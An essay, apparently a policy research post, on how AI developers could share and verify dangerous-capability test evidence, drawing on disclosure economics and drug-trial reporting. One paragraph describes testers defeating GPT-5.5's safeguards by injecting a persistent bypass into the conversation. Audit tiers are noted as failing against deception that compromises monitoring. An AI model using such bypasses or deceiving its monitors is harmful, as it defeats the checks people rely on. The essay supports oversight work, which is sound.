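An assessor can use the developer's records to count the successes again, compare a fingerprint or look for missing runs. But a record of elicitation contains only what the developer tried, so it can't include a prompt that a better team would have thought of, and the search has no natural end. Hours of work are a poor measure of how thorough the search was, since six people can spend eight weeks on ideas that don't help.

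This makes weak elicitation an unusually safe way for a developer to shade its results. A developer that spends three days improving its prompts, when three weeks would have raised the score, hasn't falsified anything. It can show its complete records and say that it followed its normal procedure. It may not even have intended the low score, because a team that hopes for one has little reason to keep improving its prompts after getting it.

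An assessor that reruns the test with the developer's prompts and tools will confirm the count but also reproduce any weakness in that setup. Retesting with different methods is more informative. If the assessor builds its own scaffold and the model solves 20 of the 40 challenges, then barring luck or a scoring error, the developer's 12 was too low as a measure of ability, regardless of the developer's records. If the model solves only 9, the developer's 12 still stands, because a model that solved a challenge once was able to solve it. For this kind of test, the group should rely on the best valid result anyone has obtained and treat it as a minimum.

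Safeguards need the same treatment. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent to build a tool that inserted a bypass into the conversation and kept it in place across steps. OpenAI reports that this method got prohibited answers to all the malicious hacking requests the company had supplied. A tester who only typed requests one at a time could easily have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger than they were.

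Developers are sometimes better than outside assessors at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat such an experiment. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and changed the final procedure in response. That was reasonable, but such a review checks only what the developer chose to try. Rival developers have the equipment, which is one reason to include them, or at least their techniques, in the retesting.

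OpenAI now advises outside testers on how to get the most out of its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with OpenAI's coding agent. This should prevent some needlessly low scores. But if testers did nothing beyond following this advice, they would miss the same things OpenAI misses.

### What the proposed standards demand

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partially. For elicitation, half a point requires a list of the methods, including prompts, tools and scaffolds. A full point requires much more detail, such as compute limits, the data used for any extra training and how the testers designed the prompts. Other criteria cover the model version, active safeguards, number of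 runs, statistical uncertainty and the results that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Developers can withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

STREAM is a standard for reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet it even if the tests were bad, as long as readers can see that they were. But a developer could leave out runs and still comply, because STREAM requires only the number of runs behind the published statistics. If a developer ran five batches and reported only one, of 30 runs, it could give the number as 30. STREAM also doesn't require transcripts beyond one sample question and answer per test.

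Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly for their detail: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM did. Between them, the reports at least partially met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria. None met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, sample questions, and the conditions under which the developer would admit that its conclusion was wrong. Without the elicitation details, readers could not judge how hard the developers had pushed their models. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

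STREAM covers little about the testers themselves, who are the main concern of *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An audit card records who the assessors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It must also justify the methods and give their assumptions and limits. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each of these points. The average was 1.25 for describing what the tests covered, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the choice and payment of assessors. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on choice and payment, including all those by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, so readers apparently had to take even independent bodies' independence on trust.

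OpenAI's 2026 guidance covers much of the same ground as STREAM and extends it to models that act as agents. It recommends that reports state the exact claim under test, the model and its scaffold, the budget and number of attempts, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance. All of this is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which gives developers considerable discretion. The AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, has been more cautious. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it would not cover a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model runs its own commands.

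### Levels of access and assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 cover what an assessor can see and do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels.

- **AL1** lets assessors question the model and read its reasoning, with and without its safeguards, for at least 20 working days. They receive basic information about its training and the developer's assurances about its own tests.
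- **AL2** adds the ability to train the model further and to see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, along with a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
- **AL3** adds full access to the model's internal workings, the developer's complete test reports and transcripts, and more time.

Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. The model's output probabilities can save a lot of testing. An assessor who can see that the model gives a dangerous answer a 1% chance doesn't need to run 300 trials in the hope of catching it.

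Charnock and colleagues put the developer's own transcripts at AL3, the top level, because they may contain hazardous information or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards. An assessor who mainly wants to run new tests can do without them until that level, but one who wants to check the developer's estimate needs them at the start. The risks are a reason to be careful about who reads the transcripts, but less of a reason to withhold them until the assessor also gets access to the model's internal workings, which is riskier to grant and which no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed commercial model.

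Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs they give are their own rough estimates, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What can escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; use of several model versions; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
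| AAL-2 | Months; deeper model access, internal documents, computing records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
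| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 looks like the lowest useful level for developers pooling evidence. At this level, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, see records of past incidents and can detect cherry-picking. At AAL-1, they take most of the developer's statements at face value, which isn't much better than accepting its risk probability. A million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

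### What assessors receive today

Assessors have often had less than AL1, particularly less time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a team can run its existing tests, but it can seldom build a new scaffold or repeat a test that went wrong, the steps that would reveal weak elicitation.

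The kind of access outside testers get has improved more than the length of time they get it for. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read its reasoning. Some companies have gone beyond AL1 in some respects. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and explained how they work and where they are weak.

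Assessors may not be free to share what they find. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under such terms, an assessor could hold a complete set of transcripts and be unable to show any of them to the other developers in a pool.

METR's exercise with four developers in early 2026 went further than these arrangements. Its assessors looked at each company's internal use of AI as a whole, whereas earlier assessments had mostly dealt with a single model at release. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. METR also describes the terms as a meaningful improvement on earlier deals that had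 required it to submit some reports for approval. Each company could still redact its own non-public information, or withdraw without public notice before approving the use of that information.

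## Does the freedom to withhold evidence undo the gain from verifying it?

A developer that shares only genuine transcripts can still choose which ones to share. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each described a seller who can't forge evidence about a product but can withhold it. Both showed that, under certain conditions, buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, so sellers disclose everything. Frontier developers meet only some of those conditions.

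### Why hiding a result can fail

Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says "there are at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

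The same reasoning applies to a developer whose tests put its model at one of five danger levels, all equally likely beforehand. The developer wants the group to believe the level is as low as possible. If all developers kept quiet, the group would estimate each model's level at the average, 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 can do better by disclosing their results, which raises the average level of those still silent.

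| Levels that disclose | Levels still silent | Group's estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |

Economists call this process unraveling. By the end, a developer at level 5 gains nothing by staying silent, because the group already puts it at 5. Vague reports don't help either. If a developer says its model solved "fewer than 20" of 40 challenges, the group can assume it solved 19.

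The argument needs a lot to be true:

- The developer can't forge evidence, and the group can check it for free.
- The group knows that the developer has evidence.
- Disclosing the evidence costs the developer nothing.
- The developer can show all its evidence, and the group can take it all in.
- The group draws the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows which results the developer would like the group to believe.
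- The developer already has its results, so the disclosure rule can't affect how much it tests.

Milgrom acknowledges that his basic model assumes an extreme form of checking. In effect, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An assessor who reads a set of transcripts can't verify that statement.

The argument also doesn't apply to soft judgments. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A developer's risk estimate of "2%" has much the same problem. When a product's quality is hard to verify, Grossman's alternative is for the seller to offer a warranty against breakdown, but a developer can't credibly promise to compensate everyone for an irreversible catastrophe.

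### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

The condition most likely to fail is that the group knows the developer has evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, as described in Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

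To apply this to a developer, let the danger r be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let q be the chance that the developer has evidence of it. A developer without evidence has to stay silent. A developer with evidence discloses it if r is below some cut-off t and hides it otherwise. The silent developers are therefore a mixture:

- Those without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their average danger is 0.5.
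- Those hiding evidence make up a share q(1 − t), and their average danger is (1 + t)/2.

The group's best estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two, which simplifies to (1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt)). A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by disclosing or hiding, so this estimate has to equal t. Setting them equal gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

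t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

If developers have evidence 60% of the time, t is (1 − 0.632)/0.6, or about 0.61. At 90%, t is (1 − 0.316)/0.9, or about 0.76.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | It hides results above | Chance that a silent developer is hiding something | Share of the possible gain that the group keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 37% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 68% | 85% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 90% | 98% |

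The last column shows how much of the possible gain in accuracy the group keeps, measured by the average squared error of its estimates. The figure would be 0% if the group learned nothing and 100% if every developer with evidence disclosed it. In this model, the freedom to withhold undoes about a third of the gain when developers have evidence 60% of the time, and 15% when they have it 90% of the time. Claims that nobody can check would not improve the estimates here, because a developer that always wants the lowest possible estimate would make the same claim whatever it knew.

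The average makes the problem look smaller than it is, though, because all the hidden results are at the dangerous end. In the first row, a silent developer with a result of 0.95 gets an estimate of 0.61. If the group's policy were to stop anything above 0.7, it would let through that developer and every other silent one. In the second row the estimate is 0.76, so the group would stop every silent developer, including the 32% that are not hiding a result.

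The value of q depends on the test. Outsiders can safely assume that a frontier developer has run standard hacking tests on a new model, but not that it has retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer may also not know what evidence it holds, as when Anthropic overlooked the transcripts that contained its January incident.

An automatic log of every run would therefore expose missing batches and also let the group treat silence about a logged test as bad news, since the group would know that a result exists. But the log alone isn't enough when tests can fail to give an answer, because a developer with a bad result can claim that the test was inconclusive. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) found that, for drug trials, a compulsory register of trials combined with a voluntary database of results can lead to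 full disclosure. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2018), by the same authors, explains that the register needs the database so that a firm that learned nothing from a trial can prove it. An AI developer should likewise file the runs that crashed or gave unclear results, with transcripts to show what went wrong.

### Costs, mixed motives and chosen runs

Disclosure can also harm the developer, usually by revealing its methods. Smith sets out a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosing carries a fixed cost c, measured as the reduction in the group's estimate that would just make up for the secrets lost. If everyone knows that the developer has evidence, the danger at the cut-off, t, plus the cost must equal the average danger of the silent developers, so t + c = (1 + t)/2, and t = 1 − 2c. Developers hide everything above 0.8 when the cost is 0.1, and everything above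 0.5 when it is 0.25. When the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

The range of withheld results is twice as wide as the disclosure cost, so even modest confidentiality concerns can lead a firm to withhold a lot of bad news. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost should depend on what the firm would be disclosing. It probably does for AI developers. A transcript of a successful attack shows how the attack was done, so the most alarming results may also have the highest disclosure cost.

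A developer's wishes may also be harder to infer than the five-level example assumes. Strong hacking ability is bad news for a safety group but may be good news for investors and customers. If they all see the same disclosures, a developer might hide a low score to avoid looking weak or a high one to avoid looking dangerous, so the group can't simply treat silence as a sign of danger. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer of a similar conflict, in which good news can provoke another party into harming the firm. In some of its equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. Giving the safety evidence to an assessor who doesn't pass it on to investors would reduce this problem.

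The group may know that evidence exists but be unable to read all of it. Milgrom examines a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N observations. The seller shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. For a developer that has run the same test several times, the most favourable run is the one with the lowest score.

Suppose a model solves 12 of the 40 challenges on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of five will average about 8.5, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

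| Number of runs | Average distance of the lowest score below the mean (standard deviations) | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.4 |

If the group knows that there were five runs and how much scores vary, it can add the 3.5 back. The corrected figure is about as accurate as the average of two runs, so the group still loses more than half the information in the five. If the group assumes five runs when there were 20, the corrected score is about two challenges too low. Under the same assumption, an honest developer that ran the test once and scored 12 would get a corrected score of 15.5. Guessing the number of runs therefore penalises developers that run few and rewards those that run many, which is another reason to log every run. An assessor who has time to read only some of the transcripts should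 choose them at random rather than let the developer choose.

The developer may also choose the test itself. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) analysed sellers who don't yet know the quality of what they are selling and can pay for a test. When sellers decide what the test reveals, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. They also find that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard needed to pass. A group of developers could do the same by agreeing on the pass mark before anyone runs the test and asking for the underlying scores.

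### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Real people may not have the "extreme skepticism" that Milgrom attributes to buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where senders could reveal or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they were told or not told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate.

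In the five-level example, suppose the group assumes that silent developers average 3.5. Developers at levels 4 and 5 then hide their results. Their true average is 4.5, so the group's estimate is one level too low. If the group later learned the true levels, it could raise its estimate to 4.5, the developers at level 4 would start disclosing, and the unraveling would continue. Without that feedback, the error can last indefinitely. Groups deciding on steps that could be catastrophic will get little feedback from outcomes, but they could create some by having an assessor inspect a random sample of the silent cases.

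A group can also make scepticism a rule, so that its members don't have to remember to be suspicious. For example, it could count every missing transcript as a success for the model. If a developer handed over 30 of 40 transcripts and five of them showed a solved challenge, the model would score 15, because the ten missing transcripts would count as solved too. Professional assessors may do better than laboratory participants even without such a rule, but they also have to get along with the companies they assess, and a rule makes it less awkward to assume the worst.

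The theory may be too pessimistic in one respect. Smith points out that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic also raised its own misalignment rating when it could have defended the lower one, which a developer that only wanted the lowest estimate would be unlikely to do. Still, a group can't tell from a candid disclosure what else the developer has withheld.

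### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

The obvious remedy for withholding is to make disclosure compulsory. The main objection is that a company can avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite gave an early version of this objection in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), and later work has confirmed that companies can have more reason to gather information when disclosure is voluntary.

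Suppose a developer hasn't yet tested its model, must disclose any result it gets, and is trusted by everyone to comply. If it doesn't test, the group estimates the model's danger level at 3. If it does, the estimate will be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which also averages 3. The developer would pay for the test without lowering the estimate on average, so it doesn't test.

If disclosure is voluntary and testing is secret, developers have less reason to remain untested. Suppose the group still estimates 3 for a silent developer. The developer could then test in secret, disclose a 1 or a 2, and otherwise keep quiet, for an average estimate of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/5, or 2.4. If testing is cheap, the group will expect this and become suspicious of silence, until unraveling pushes its estimate for a silent developer to 5. A developer that hasn't tested can't prove that it hasn't, so it has to run the test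 and disclose the result to avoid being put at 5. The group's suspicion therefore pushes developers to test as well as to disclose. A trusted duty to disclose removes that suspicion.

The strength of this effect depends on how the group treats untested models. Suppose the group allows any step with an estimate up to 3.5. An untested developer has an estimate of 3, so it can go ahead, and a test could only stop it. If the limit is 2.5, the group will refuse an untested developer, but a test gives the developer a two in five chance of approval. The developer then has a reason to test even though it must disclose the result.

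Dahm and colleagues' 2018 paper adds enforcement to the model. A firm can pay for a test that either shows whether its product is harmful or is inconclusive. An agency has a chance ρ of discovering any harm independently, and it fines the firm if it finds that the firm knew. Hiding a bad result earns the firm a profit π if the agency finds nothing, so the fine must be at least π(1 − ρ)/ρ to deter hiding it. This is nine times the profit when the chance of detection is 10%, and equal to the profit when it is 50%. But π also rises with ρ, because the public trusts a product more when an agency that is likely to detect harm finds none.

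Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting in this model, but it also makes firms less willing to test, even when it is too weak to stop concealment. Dahm and colleagues construct a case in which it is best to enforce the rule imperfectly and let some information stay hidden. They don't conclude that disclosure rules are a mistake, and enforcement often left society better off in the examples they explored. By contrast, Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding rise or when buyers become more likely to catch them. A group of developers that plans to rely on fines should therefore not assume that larger fines will produce more evidence.

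*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) makes the strongest argument for leaving a developer some privacy. In its model, a company and a decision-maker both want to avoid releasing a dangerous product, but the decision-maker demands more certainty. Testing is free until a deadline. The decision-maker either sees the tests as they happen or sees only what the company chooses to disclose.

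Suppose that a developer and its group both start 95% sure that a model is safe. The group will approve the model if the group remains at least 90% sure, but the developer would be content with 60%. A full programme of tests would prove a safe model safe 95% of the time and expose a dangerous one 78% of the time. Everyone's confidence falls as the tests go on without a clear answer, reaching 81% if the whole programme is inconclusive.

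When the group can watch the tests, the developer stops as soon as confidence falls to 90%, because the group still approves then, and further inconclusive tests would lead to a refusal that the developer would consider mistaken. Nobody learns whether the remaining tests would have exposed a danger. When testing is hidden, the developer runs every test. If one proves the model dangerous, the developer reports it, because it doesn't want to release a dangerous model either. Otherwise it reports nothing. The group approves the model as it would have if it had been watching, except when one of the extra tests has proved the model dangerous, so both sides gain.

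The advantage disappears if the numbers change. The table applies Herresthal's formulas to this example, for the outcome that the developer likes best.

| Certainty the group demands | Certainty the developer demands | Effect of hiding the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Both sides gain |
| 90% | 75% | The developer gains and the group loses |
| 97% | 60% | The developer gains and the group loses |
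| 99% | 60% | No difference |

In the second row, the developer cares enough about safety to finish the tests even when the group is watching, so secrecy only lets it hide an inconclusive result. In the third row, the group would have refused without new evidence, so the developer had no reason to stop testing early. In the last row, the group is so demanding that it won't approve anything without seeing proof.

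Hidden testing therefore helps the group only when the two sides are far apart and the group would have approved the step without seeing any evidence. A group considering a possibly catastrophic and irreversible step shouldn't be ready to approve it before seeing the evidence, so it falls in the third or fourth row. Herresthal also finds that hidden testing brings no benefit when the company doesn't care whether the product is safe.

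Even in the first row, the group would do better than under complete secrecy if it saw the evidence some of the time, just rarely enough that the developer kept testing. With these numbers, the best rate is about 61%. If the developer demanded only 40% certainty, the best rate would fall to about 21%. A real group couldn't calculate this rate, because it wouldn't know how much certainty the developer privately demands.

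The simplest reply to this objection is to require developers to run the tests as well as report the results. A developer that must run an agreed set of tests an agreed number of times can't protect itself by staying ignorant or by stopping while the results are still good enough. There must be a consequence for skipping tests, though, as Herresthal notes that drug companies often don't carry out follow-up studies that regulators have requested. A group of developers could agree that no step goes ahead if a required test is missing.

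This reply is convincing for standard tests but less so for elicitation effort and exploratory research. A developer that must test and disclose still has a reason to put little work into elicitation. The group also can't require a test that nobody has thought of yet, and much of the most useful evidence comes from researchers following up something odd. If every odd result can lead to a pause, managers may discourage their staff from looking into them. The group could lessen these problems by letting the assessor repeat the required tests with its own methods, and by promising that an exploratory result won't trigger a pause until someone has confirmed it.

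### Can rivals make up for a trusting group?

Unraveling relies on the group's suspicion, but an opponent's disclosures can sometimes replace it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) studies this possibility. Suppose a rival holds the same evidence as the developer and wants the group's estimate to be as high as possible, while the group naively reads silence as 3. The developer discloses the true level if it is 1 or 2, and the rival discloses it if it is 4 or 5. If it is 3, neither has a reason to speak, but the group already assumes 3, so its estimate is correct in every case.

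For this to work, the two parties must have opposing interests and equal access to the evidence. Rival developers often have opposing interests when one of them is about to take a step that the others can't yet match. If they all hope to take the same step soon, each may prefer not to challenge the others' weak evidence. Equal access is the bigger problem. A rival can test a model that is on sale, but not one that a competitor uses only internally, and it doesn't have the competitor's incident logs.

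Product safety testing shows what rivals can do when they have access to a product. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, observe that firms have a reason to test competitors' products for violations, because proof of one can get the product taken off the market. They find that a regulator's own testing can crowd out testing by competitors and even reduce firms' efforts to comply. Relying on competitors to test, with the regulator only checking the evidence they bring, works in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high quality. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well. But rivals can start testing only after release, which is too late if release is the irreversible step.

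Unequal access can also affect what a company decides to build. In *Disclosure and Choice* (2014), by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, an agent chooses between a project that is certain to be worth 4 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. He wants an observer to value the result highly, and he has evidence of it half the time. Suppose the observer expects him to choose the certain project and so values an undisclosed result at 4. If he secretly picks the gamble, he can disclose a 6 and hide a 0, so the observer values his result at 4.5 on average. The observer works this out, so the agent ends up choosing the gamble and the observer's valuation averages 3, the gamble's true average. A developer that can hide bad results has a similar reason to prefer an erratic training method to a predictable one, even if the predictable one is safer on average.

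Ben-Porath and colleagues then add a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the result. The agent still takes too much risk if he is more likely than the challenger to have evidence, and becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have it. He makes the best choice only when their chances are equal, and rival developers' access to one another's evidence is far from equal. Even without a challenger, though, the agent chooses well if the observer's chance of seeing the result doesn't depend on whether it is good or bad. An assessor could arrange this by inspecting a developer's results on dates fixed in advance, whether or not the developer wants to show them.

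## Has access to raw evidence corrected biased reporting in other industries?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes close to being an assessor that sees a company's results, good or bad. Before starting a trial to support an application for approval, a company must register the trial and file a plan that names the main outcome and the method of analysis. When it applies, it must report the results using that method and submit the raw data on individual patients. FDA statisticians then rerun the analysis. If the company switched to a more favorable outcome, it would contradict its own plan.

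Medical journals see only the articles that companies and researchers send them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured selective reporting by collecting the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and searching for a journal article on each trial.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
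|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. Those 11 articles presented another result as if it were the main outcome, and nine of them left out the failed main outcome. As a result, 94% of the trials in the published articles appeared positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

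The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured this by effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by how much patients' results vary. Across all the drugs, it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

Missing trials explain only part of the inflation. By the FDA's figures, the published trials alone had an effect size of 0.37, so omitting trials added about 0.06, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials added about 0.04. An assessor who checked only for missing trials would have overlooked about two-fifths of the inflation.

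All 12 drugs still beat placebo. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in articles covering several trials.

The FDA had the evidence all along, but doctors kept reading a literature that overstated how well the drugs worked. Turner's team had to get the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. This case is relevant to whether assessors should publish, on which Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues. A private assessor can protect a decision it controls, as the FDA controls drug approval, but everyone else depends on the company's account until the assessor publishes.

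### Has trial registration helped?

In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that registering a trial in advance would be a condition of publication. In 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

A 2022 follow-up with the same title, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15 accurately. Journals reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs, whose trials the follow-up counted slightly differently from the original study. Journals inflated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, from 0.24 to 0.29, half as much as for the older drugs.

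That is a real improvement, but it rests on few drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs showed no reporting bias. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause the improvement. Enforcement has been weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. The journal editors' rule didn't depend on fines, and a group of AI developers could copy it by refusing to count results from any test that wasn't registered beforehand.

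AI developers could also easily adopt advance plans. A developer that had declared success within ten attempts as its main measure couldn't emphasize the lower single-attempt rate instead without readers noticing.

The FDA's verdicts are harder to reproduce for AI. Psychiatrists have accepted scales for depression, and every new trial measures much the same thing in new patients, so the FDA can judge that a trial failed. A hacking test is even easier to repeat, because the same model can take it many times. But it takes several guesses to get from the test score to the outcome the group cares about, and no trial can measure that outcome directly.

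### The full reports on Tamiflu

A journal article summarises a clinical trial in a few pages, while the company's clinical study report, which includes the plan, the analysis and many tables of results, can run to thousands of pages. The longest fight over such reports concerned oseltamivir, a flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug, and its health department said it would cut hospital admissions and save lives.

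*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of the official claims that Tamiflu reduces complications and hospital admissions to one 2003 article that combined ten of Roche's own trials. The FDA knew of the same trials, concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and required Roche to say so on the label.

The three belonged to a team at the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence. In December 2009 Roche promised to release full reports on the ten trials within days. It supplied about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total, then stopped and gave a series of reasons. Roche said the team already had all the detail it needed, and questioned the team's independence. Roche had earlier offered a confidentiality contract that would have barred the team from revealing that the contract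 existed.

The team got tens of thousands more pages from the European Medicines Agency. But the agency itself had never received the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them. In April 2013, Roche offered the reports on all 74 of its trials, after editing by its own staff to protect patients and "legitimate commercial interests", as Cohen (2013) reported in *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*.

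Even the partial reports showed how many trials there had been, and that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published articles didn't report them. The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones et al., 2014), drew on 107 clinical study reports for Tamiflu and a similar drug. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It also found that one extra patient vomited for every 22 treated.

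The argument over Tamiflu (oseltamivir) continued after the reanalysis. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson et al., 2015) used patient-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. Among patients with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. Roche funded this work through an unrestricted grant, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*.

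The two teams differed in which patients they included and which complications they counted. Dobson and colleagues' result on admissions came from patients with confirmed flu, and they counted chest complications that led to antibiotics. Jefferson and colleagues included everyone in the trials and counted complications that were classed as serious or made patients drop out. They also found that treated adults were less likely to show a large rise in antibodies, which is one of the usual signs of infection, so the drug itself may affect who counts as infected.

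Later evidence has mostly favoured the sceptics. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (2025), a review of 73 trials of flu drugs, found that Tamiflu (oseltamivir) had little or no effect on hospital admissions, even for high-risk patients. Flu specialists interviewed in CIDRAP News' *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices* rejected that conclusion. In June 2026 investigators presented results from the REMAP-CAP trial which suggest that the drug may harm critically ill patients, according to *Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?* on the podcast Communicable. Rereading Roche's reports on otherwise healthy adults could not have settled whether it does.

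So the reports turned a confident official claim into a dispute about a few identifiable choices, each of which outsiders can now debate. I think AI developers should expect little more than this from exchanging transcripts as a group.

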